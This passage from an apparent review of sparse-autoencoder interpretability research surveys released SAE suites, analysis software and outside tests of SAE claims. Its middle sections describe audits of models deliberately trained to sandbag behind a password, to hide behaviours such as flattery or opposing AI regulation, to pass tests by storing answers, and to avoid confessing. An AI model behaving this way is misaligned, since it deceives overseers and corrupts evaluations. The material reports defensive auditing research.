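| OpenAI, GPT-2 Small | Yes | Yes | Yes, MIT licence | – | Public |
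| Gemma Scope | Yes, on Neuronpedia | No | Yes, CC-BY-4.0 | Private | Public, custom licence |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Yes, on Neuronpedia | Some code, extent unclear | Yes, CC-BY-4.0 | Private, except the chat prompts | Public |
| Llama Scope | Software for making one | Yes | Yes | Public | Public |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | – | – | Yes | Builds on work with public chat data | Public |
| Qwen-Scope | Yes, on Neuronpedia | Apparently not | Yes, custom licence | Private | Public |

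## What can outside researchers do with the released tools?

To use a released SAE, a researcher needs software that copies activations out of a running model, passes them through the encoder, shows what each feature responds to, and puts changed activations back into the model. Small non-profits and academic groups wrote most of this software, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use it to present some of their own work.

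### Capturing activations

The usual code for running a language model returns its predictions and discards the activations. Researchers capture the activations with hooks, small functions that run when the model reaches a chosen point. A hook can copy the activation at that point or replace it with another.

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda first wrote, gives these points standard names, so "blocks.12.hook_resid_post" refers to the residual stream after layer 12 in any model it supports. One command runs a prompt and returns the predictions and the activations. Version 3 works with more than 9,000 models.

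nnsight does a similar job while leaving the model's original code in place. It comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project that David Bau leads at Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, report that Neuronpedia now uses nnsight for Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

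### Training and loading SAEs

SAELens is a library for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained. Its first listed author is Joseph Bloom, who made the GPT-2 Small SAEs of early 2024. David Chanin now develops it at Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia.

SAELens can load some SAEs by name, including Gemma Scope and OpenAI's set for GPT-2 Small. It can also load Gemma Scope 2, and Google's download page for one part of that suite, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, has instructions. SAEs trained with other libraries may need a custom loader, a short program that converts one file format into another.

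SAELens can also produce artificial activations from known directions, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did in 2022. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe a standard set with 16,000 such directions, which they have used to compare five SAE designs.

Other libraries mainly serve people who train their own SAEs. Samuel Marks and other academic researchers wrote dictionary_learning. EleutherAI maintains sparsify, which computes activations during training and doesn't store them. This saves disk space, but anyone who wants to try several settings has to run the language model again for each one. OpenMOSS, a Fudan University group, maintains Language-Model-SAEs, the software it used for the Llama Scope suite.

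### Describing, browsing and steering

EleutherAI also has a library for automated interpretation, called Delphi. It uses a language model to predict only which of several new texts will activate a feature. This costs less than the method of Cunningham and colleagues, who had a language model predict how strongly the feature would activate on every token.

Neuronpedia lets people explore features without writing code. Johnny Lin started it as a site where visitors wrote explanations of neurons, and later used it to host SAEs. Each feature has a page with a written description. For some models, visitors can also run their own text and steer the model. Chanin and colleagues count more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features for Gemma 3 alone. Google DeepMind's demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 on the site focuses on features related to safety.

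The descriptions depend a good deal on the method the site uses to write them. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a method that also uses the tokens a feature makes more likely, because some features are easier to understand from the word they lead the model to write next than from the text they respond to. Lin and colleagues found that the usual method gave descriptions like "snippets of code" for neurons in a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. They wrote a method specifically for Python, which produced more useful labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

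Neuronpedia's first donors came through the crowdfunding site Manifund, according to Lin's page there, *Neuronpedia*. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks from AI, later supported Neuronpedia. Decode now collects donations for Neuronpedia and SAELens through a host organisation, Ashgro. In March 2025, the site released its code and about 4 terabytes of data (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*), so others can run their own copy if the funding stops.

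Neuronpedia focuses less on SAEs than it did in 2024. In 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced tools for several other methods, including Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short written descriptions. The site was still adding SAEs in May and June of that year.

### Tracing computation with circuit-tracer

Researchers who want to know how one feature leads to another usually use transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library for this. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as part of the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia.

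Anthropic developed the circuit-tracing method on its own models, but outsiders have no transcoders for Claude. For Gemma 2, the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the transcoders from Gemma Scope, so its users apply Anthropic's method with Google DeepMind's transcoders. The library's documentation also lists transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, gpt-oss and several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The library doesn't work with the residual-stream SAEs from Qwen-Scope and Goodfire.

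For a given prompt, the library builds an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect each other and the output:

1. Run the prompt and record every active transcoder feature. Also record each layer's error, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses.
2. Choose the next tokens to explain. By default, these are the likeliest ones that together have 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.
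3. Calculate the direct effect of each input token, feature and error on each later feature and on the chosen tokens.
4. Remove the least important parts. The default settings keep the features and other nodes that account for 80% of the influence.
5. Change some of the remaining features and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a feature for Texas has a strength of 2, and its connection to a later feature for Austin has a weight of 0.3. The Texas feature then adds 0.6 to the Austin feature's input. If errors add another 0.6, the graph leaves half of that input unexplained. So Anthropic says the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

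The graphs also can't show why the model attended to a particular word, because they hold fixed the attention patterns that determine how much information each token takes from the others. OpenMOSS has extended the method with features for attention, and Neuronpedia offers this version for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

Much of the later work on circuit-tracer came from outside Anthropic. Decode Research hosts the code, and Lin and colleagues report that Hanna worked with Zheng Zhao to support transcoders trained by a group at Meta. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a post by Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, collects replications and extensions of the method.

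| Software | Use | Main developers | Released SAEs or transcoders it works with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Capturing and changing activations | Open-source contributors | SAEs for any supported model, through SAELens |
| nnsight | Capturing and changing activations | National Deep Inference Fabric | SAEs for most open models, through SAELens |
| SAELens | Training and loading SAEs | Decode Research | OpenAI's for GPT-2 Small, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2; others with a custom loader |
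| dictionary_learning, sparsify, Language-Model-SAEs | Training SAEs | Marks and other academics; EleutherAI; OpenMOSS | Mainly SAEs trained with the same library |
| Delphi | Describing features | EleutherAI | Mainly SAEs trained with sparsify |
| Neuronpedia | Browsing and steering | Decode Research | OpenAI's for GPT-2 Small, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope |
| circuit-tracer | Tracing computation | Hanna and Piotrowski, with Anthropic and Decode Research | Transcoders for Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and gpt-oss |

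### A session with Gemma Scope

SAELens' *Usage Guide* has code for most of a basic session. One example uses the prompt "The capital of France is" with Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough for the free graphics processors on Google's Colab service.

1. Choose an SAE by site, layer, width and L0. The guide uses one for the residual stream after layer 12, with about 16,000 features. The layers are numbered from zero, so this is the 13th of 26. Of the SAEs with different values of L0 for this layer and width, SAELens labels one "canonical" for users who have no preference.
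2. Load the SAE and the base version of Gemma 2 2B.
3. Run the prompt, copy the activations after layer 12 and pass them through the encoder. Each token's activation has 2,304 numbers, and the encoder turns it into about 16,000 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.
4. Sort the strengths for the last token, "is", and note the ten strongest features.
5. Look up these features on Neuronpedia by number, and read their descriptions and the texts that activate them.
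6. Test the descriptions on new text. If one of them is "capital cities", the feature should respond to "The capital of Japan is" but not to "The company raised capital".
7. Steer with one feature by setting it to a chosen strength as the model writes, then compare the result with the unsteered text.

The ten strongest features may not be the ones that produce the answer, as in Templeton and colleagues' Kobe Bryant example. To find the features that do, the researcher can set each active feature to zero in turn and measure how much the probability of "Paris" falls.

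For steering, the strongest activation on the feature's Neuronpedia page is a sensible initial upper limit, because much larger values push the model outside its normal range. Testing a few random features at similar strengths also helps. If they change the text just as much, the effect may have little to do with what the chosen feature represents.

SAELens normally replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which includes the reconstruction error. Suppose one number in the activation is 10, the SAE reconstructs it as 9, and removing a feature lowers it to 7. The number has dropped by 3, but only 2 of that comes from removing the feature. A setting in SAELens adds the missing 1 back, which gives 8. One of the guide's examples for nnsight removes the ten strongest features without this correction, so anyone who copies it will measure the effects of the removal and the reconstruction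 error together.

### Mistakes that spoil the results

Many mistakes in a session like this produce no error message. An SAE accepts any activation with the right number of entries, and in Gemma 2 2B the residual stream after every layer and the output of every MLP each have 2,304. If a researcher takes the activation from the wrong place, the encoder still returns features that have descriptions on Neuronpedia, but the descriptions don't apply to that activation.

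Researchers can easily be off by one layer because libraries use different names for the same point. The Hugging Face library, which many people use to run open models, can return a list of residual-stream activations that starts with the activation before the first layer. The activation after layer 12 is therefore number 13 on the list.

The scale of the activations also matters. By default, the older TransformerLens loading command adjusts a model's weights to make them easier to analyse. This can change the activations, and most SAEs were trained on unadjusted ones. Suppose a Gemma Scope feature has a threshold of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 0.8. Ignoring the encoder's constant, halving the model's activations lowers the pre-activation to about 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the feature doesn't activate. The guide therefore recommends a loading command that leaves the weights unchanged,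 as version 3 of TransformerLens does by default.

A researcher may also pick an SAE trained on a different version of the model than the one they are studying. In the names of the Gemma SAEs, "pt" stands for the pretrained base model and "it" for the chat version. Even if a base model's SAE works on the chat version, it may not work on a model that someone has trained further to behave strangely.

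Researchers can quickly catch many of these mistakes by measuring L0 and the reconstruction error on ordinary text and comparing them with the published values. If an SAE should have about 80 active features per token and has 900, something is wrong. The measurements should exclude the first token, because its activation is often much larger than the others and can distort the averages.

### An audit for sandbagging

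In the session above, the researcher starts with a question whose answer they already know. An auditor's task is harder because they must find out what, if anything, is wrong with an unfamiliar model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with a contest between two teams. Most of the authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging means that a model hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. The red team trained five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained the five models.

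After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Linear probes for deception had worked better than reading the models' answers, but the benign models' odd behavior also triggered the probes.

The blue team didn't use SAEs during the game because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. The group did have the expertise, since Joseph Bloom co-wrote the paper. Ready-made SAEs wouldn't have covered every model. Goodfire had released one for Llama 3.3 70B, and Cedar and Oak were versions of that model, but the benign models weren't.

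After the game, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE to Cedar and Oak, which they now knew were both sandbaggers. Some of the most active features seemed relevant, with descriptions that mentioned programming errors, hedging or refusal. Such features appeared more often than in the original Llama, where more of the top features concerned the task itself, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

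The researchers examined a feature that Goodfire's automated description links to the assistant admitting it might be wrong. In Cedar, the feature was more active on the tests than on ordinary conversations, and this difference was larger than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But the feature wasn't among the most active, so an auditor might never have looked at it, and its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. It also wasn't stronger overall in Cedar than in the original model, and the difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for its lower level on ordinary conversations. The blue team couldn't have made these comparisons because it didn't have the original model or the password.

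The original Llama also produced a warning sign. Its most active feature on the tests had a description about refusing an unethical request, although Llama refused nothing. An auditor who didn't know the model was benign could easily have accused it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped. Their results show that an SAE can provide hints, but they couldn't measure how often those hints would have led the blue team to the right answer, because they already knew which models were sandbagging.

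### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having an AI agent carry out the audits. Anthropic had already run an auditing game with human teams, but people who have learned the answer can't play again. An agent starts afresh each time, so every audit could be repeated with different tools. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its Fellows programme, and Aidan Ewart had co-written the September 2023 paper on Pythia.

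The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from invented documents that described a model with that behaviour. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and confession training.

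The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could chat with the target model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tools.

The SAE tool used Goodfire's SAE at layer 50. The researchers prepared its output as follows:

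1. Run the target model on 50 general prompts that ask about its behaviour.
2. Record the 50 most active features for each token, along with Goodfire's descriptions of them.
3. Have a language model discard features that concern only grammar or formatting.
4. Have it judge whether the remaining features for each token share a theme, and discard the tokens where they don't.

The agent received what was left. It couldn't run the SAE on its own prompts, so it couldn't use one clue to look for another. AuditBench therefore tests only one, fairly restrictive way of using an SAE.

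With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools didn't need access to the target model's activations. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and collected the target's responses. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the target continued plain text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when it was given the first words of its reply. Without the second model to write prompts, these techniques did no better than chat alone.

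SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. The other tools that used activations had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, the five activation-based tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they averaged almost 4 percentage points less than chat alone. Steering the target towards honesty had a success rate of 22.3%, worse than using no tool, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

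The SAE did help with one of the models that opposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific policies. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. The model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop and adjust their tools, so the SAE may help less with a new model.

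In other cases, the SAE provided a useful clue, but the agent didn't follow it up. For example, one model wrote code that passed tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for stored answers. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. A more capable agent might do better.

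Both audits applied an SAE for the original Llama to models that had received further training. If that training created new directions in the activations, the SAE may have left them in its reconstruction error, so they would not appear in the features or their descriptions. Testing this would require training SAEs on the altered models, which the blue team had not done because of the expense.

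## Do the claims hold up when others test them?

The two audits tested SAEs only for finding hidden behaviour. Other researchers have tested the broader claims that an SAE recovers real parts of a model's computation, and that those parts are readable and useful. Outsiders have found readable features in many models. But since 2025 they have also found such features in untrained models, and simpler methods have done better on most practical tasks.

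### Different features from the same data

If an SAE recovers concepts that exist in the model, training it twice should give roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this at EleutherAI. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

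Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to work out which ones corresponded. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 in one SAE has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with features B1 and B2 in the other, and A2 has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with them. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, because pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, would leave A2 with B2 and give a total of only 1.0. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

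Two SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in each SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Descriptions of the unshared features scored lower on average, but many scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although the closest feature in the other SAE was unrelated. A single SAE therefore misses readable features that another training run would have found.

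The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active per token, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs improved reconstruction, but their features depended more on chance than those of ReLU and gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared.

Nobody could have discovered this effect of the random seed from Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind started all the SAEs in it from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose, who learned this from the team, think the shared seed probably explains why another study could match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up a model's activations. Their results rule out the stronger idea that it lists the features the model "truly" uses.

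### Readable features in untrained models

Features that reappear in every run could still reflect patterns in the text, not anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues had checked for this in 2023 by scrambling the weights of their one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

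1. The normal trained model.
2. A copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread.
3. A copy with random weights everywhere except in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.
4. The model as it was before any training, which EleutherAI has published.
5. A control, in which the trained model received a new random list of numbers for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

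Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the random models were close to those for the trained model, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew.

Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse, since any passage mentions only a few of the things it could mention. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few nonzero entries. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

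Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z still produce the result. An SAE could find those entries even though the layer has only mixed up its input. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They don't know which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

The trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens each feature responded to. In a random model, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. In a trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Training had therefore changed what the SAEs found, but the average description score didn't reflect the change. The researchers claim only that high scores can't prove that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

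### Tests with known answers and random directions

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge showed that an SAE can recover the directions behind artificial data, but they used only twice as many directions as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, a ratio closer to that of real SAEs, and combined about 20 directions in each activation. They gave every SAE exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, an advantage nobody has with a real model.

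When all the directions were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (nested) SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but the BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions (cosine above 0.8). The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. In a more realistic version, where a few directions were common and most were rare, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

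TopK's success depends on choosing the right number of active features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another experiment on artificial data in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the directions with 20 active features per input and 23.4% with 50. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. Real features also tend to occur together, and Korznikov and colleagues did not include this in their experiments.

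For real activations, where the true features are unknown, they compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones that could learn less. They trained each SAE, with about 74,000 features, on 500 million tokens of residual stream activations from Gemma 2 2B. One kind of restricted SAE had its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another had its encoder directions fixed that way. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

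The SAEs with partly movable directions did almost as well as ordinary ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and their descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to facts, they scored up to 0.78, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. SAEs with fixed decoder directions explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the edits. They still matched an ordinary SAE, at 0.70, when a single feature was used to classify texts by a known concept. With tens of thousands of features, some will fit a given concept by chance.

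The closest matches are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because features held to a cosine of 0.8 with their random starts could still learn a good deal about the model. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with that perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The SAEs with fully fixed parts are a better test of what randomness can achieve, and ordinary SAEs clearly beat them on reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

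Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the model uses the edited direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how such an edit can mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for cities in France and −1 for cities in Japan, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. A researcher moves the French activation, (1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1) until its position in that direction matches that of the Japanese activation, (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). The edit has changed the second number, so the model's answer may change too, even though the model never used this route before the edit.

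### How much a description shows

Of the three claims, readability has done best in outside tests. Independent groups have found readable features in Pythia, Gemma and Llama models, and a typical description score in the study by Korznikov and colleagues was about 0.9. But a vague description is often enough to score well on their test, which only requires telling 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 random texts that didn't.

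Suppose a feature responds only to French cities, but its description is "cities". A test uses 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. The description correctly predicts all 50 activating texts. If 2 of the random texts mention a city, it gets the other 48 right, for a total score of 98%. If the 50 non-activating texts all mentioned cities in Germany or Japan, the same description would score 50%.

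Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a description as well supported only if it passes tests with such near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. They rate a description as weakly supported if the only evidence is selected texts that activate the feature. Much of what people see in a feature viewer is this weaker kind of evidence.

### What SAEBench measures

Most papers on new SAE designs reported how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether improvements on that measure carried over to anything researchers cared about. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored them with eight metrics.

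| Metric | What gives a high score |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | One feature, or a few, can classify texts by a known concept |
| Absorption | A general feature stays active when a narrower one also applies |
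| RAVEL | An edit changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves the others alone |
| Unlearning | Suppressing certain features removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few features stops a classifier from using an unwanted clue, such as gender when it predicts professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

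The results confirmed one of the labs' main claims from 2024, that the newer activation functions improve reconstruction. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction. With fewer than 100 active features per token, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth in reconstruction but led on five of the eight metrics at the sparsity levels people usually choose. ReLU SAEs, which ranked last in reconstruction, were the best at classifying texts with a single feature when more than 200 features were active per token.

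Absorption helps explain why the rankings differ. An SAE that absorbs a general feature into narrower ones needs fewer active features per token, so it looks more efficient on the usual measure. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

Dictionary size had a similar effect. Increasing it from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and description scores for every design. It also worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and made most designs worse at isolating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues gave all the SAEs the same amount of training data, so the larger ones may have been less fully trained. They found no sparsity level that was best for every task, and recommended 50 to 150 active features per token as a compromise.

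### Noise in the benchmark itself

David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later examined whether six of its metrics could be trusted in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). One of the six was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. He left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific fault.

To measure noise, he scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random choices made during scoring. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for sae-probes, but 23% for TPP with 50 features removed. The TPP scores of two SAEs scored once each must therefore differ by about 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise, and the average score was only 0.094.

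Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training, when scores on a sensible metric should improve. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. For two of the four SAEs, SCR scores fell even with the standard 10 features removed.

Artificial data allowed a more direct test, because Chanin could build a perfect SAE from the known directions. At the standard setting, this perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores at the same setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. Sparse probing scores correlated much more strongly with this recovery, at 0.48 to 0.87, on tasks the SAEs could be expected to handle. But on the easier tasks, sparse probing couldn't distinguish between good SAEs, because nearly all of them scored above 0.99.

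Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins came from those metrics. A third was on RAVEL, which tests edits to facts, and partly random SAEs had matched ordinary ones on that test. The other two were on absorption, which Chanin didn't check, and sparse probing, where Karvonen and colleagues had found only small differences between designs.

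Small improvements are even harder to confirm. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. The variants differed reliably on only 7 of 34 measurements, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. If a paper compares two similar designs with one training run each, the difference it reports may therefore be due to chance.

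### Detecting a known concept

A user may not care whether a feature is real or unique if it does a job well. The most direct test of usefulness is to compare how well an SAE and a linear probe on the original activations detect a concept chosen in advance, such as whether a text is about sport. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran this test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Two of their co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope, so this criticism came partly from people who had built SAEs.

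SAE probes had a reasonable chance of beating probes on raw activations when the training data was poor. A probe on raw activations has thousands of inputs and can easily fit accidental patterns in a small set of examples. A probe that uses a single SAE feature is less likely to do this if the feature already matches the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore included cases with few examples, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. According to Chanin, probes built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression in all of these conditions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety-related task that year.

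Other researchers had reported that SAE features beat ordinary activations at classification. Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the baseline. The favourable study compared SAE classifiers with probes that saw only the activation for a text's last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also tried probes that learned how much weight to give every token, the advantage of SAEs that combined information from all tokens shrank. The two studies differed in other ways too, so the baseline may not explain all of the disagreement.

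### Steering against simpler methods

Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built *AxBench* (2025) to compare ways of steering a model towards a concept. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the researcher steers it towards a concept such as baseball. GPT-4o then rates the reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

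score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A fluent and relevant poem that mentions baseball awkwardly might get 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. A fluent and relevant poem that never mentions baseball gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. Steering too weakly fails to bring in the concept, and steering too strongly usually ruins the fluency.

Two simpler methods worked much better than steering with SAE features. One was asking for the concept in the prompt. The other used a direction found by subtracting the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Templeton and colleagues had tried this kind of comparison on Claude with a handful of examples, and SAE features did better there.

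Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had chosen its features badly. It relied on the automated descriptions on Neuronpedia, which can be wrong about what a feature does. They matched features to concepts with labelled data:

1. Collect posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users add tags such as "baseball" to their posts.
2. For each Gemma Scope feature, measure the fraction of tokens in each post on which it is active.
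3. Find the tag that this fraction predicts best, with a score that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.
4. Discard features that have little effect on the model's output.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs of features and tags.

Steering with these features scored close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, because companies train chat models to follow prompts. Prompting is still the better choice for someone who only wants the output, such as a poem about baseball.

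The reply's method needs labelled examples, so it loses the main advantage SAEs have over supervised methods. The reply keeps only the best-fitting pairs, and its LoRA scores seem to come from AxBench, which used different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all, so better selection may not explain the whole gain. They call their work a partial rebuttal, but it makes it likely that AxBench underestimated what the SAEs could do.

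A comparison on a different task also favoured the simpler method. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Subtracting average activations scored 84.5, and doing the same with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods steered at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

Results can also vary greatly with the wording of the prompt. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B that the survey cites, using sentiment features raised a classification score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

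### Looking for unknown concepts

AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues both tested SAEs on concepts that someone had already named. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues objected to this in their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In their view, losing to a probe on known concepts is weak evidence of how well SAEs find new ones.

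The argument is sound within its limits, but it needs its own evidence. AuditBench tested discovery, and SAEs helped little, though the auditor could use them only in a restricted way. Also, if 35% of an SAE's features appear in none of eight other runs, as in the seed experiments, a researcher who finds no feature for a concept can't conclude that the model lacks that concept.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give the most recent overview, from October 2026, and their practical advice largely follows this division. For a known concept, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe. For steering, they suggest trying directions taken straight from the activations before turning to an SAE. They think an SAE is more worthwhile when the same set of features can help answer many questions or lead to discoveries, or when a test has shown it to be more efficient or more precise than the alternatives.

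They also give examples of useful systems that include SAEs. One system removes language-marking features from a search engine's representations, so that a query finds relevant documents in other languages.

### What outsiders still can't retest

All of these tests needed open model weights, but many didn't need anyone else's SAEs.

| Test | Models | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia, Llama 3 8B and others | Trained for the study |
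| Heap and colleagues | Pythia | Trained for the study |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | Trained for the study |
| SAEBench | Gemma 2, Pythia-160M | Over 200 trained for the study, plus Gemma Scope |
| Chanin | Mainly Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope for noise, others trained for the study |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope |

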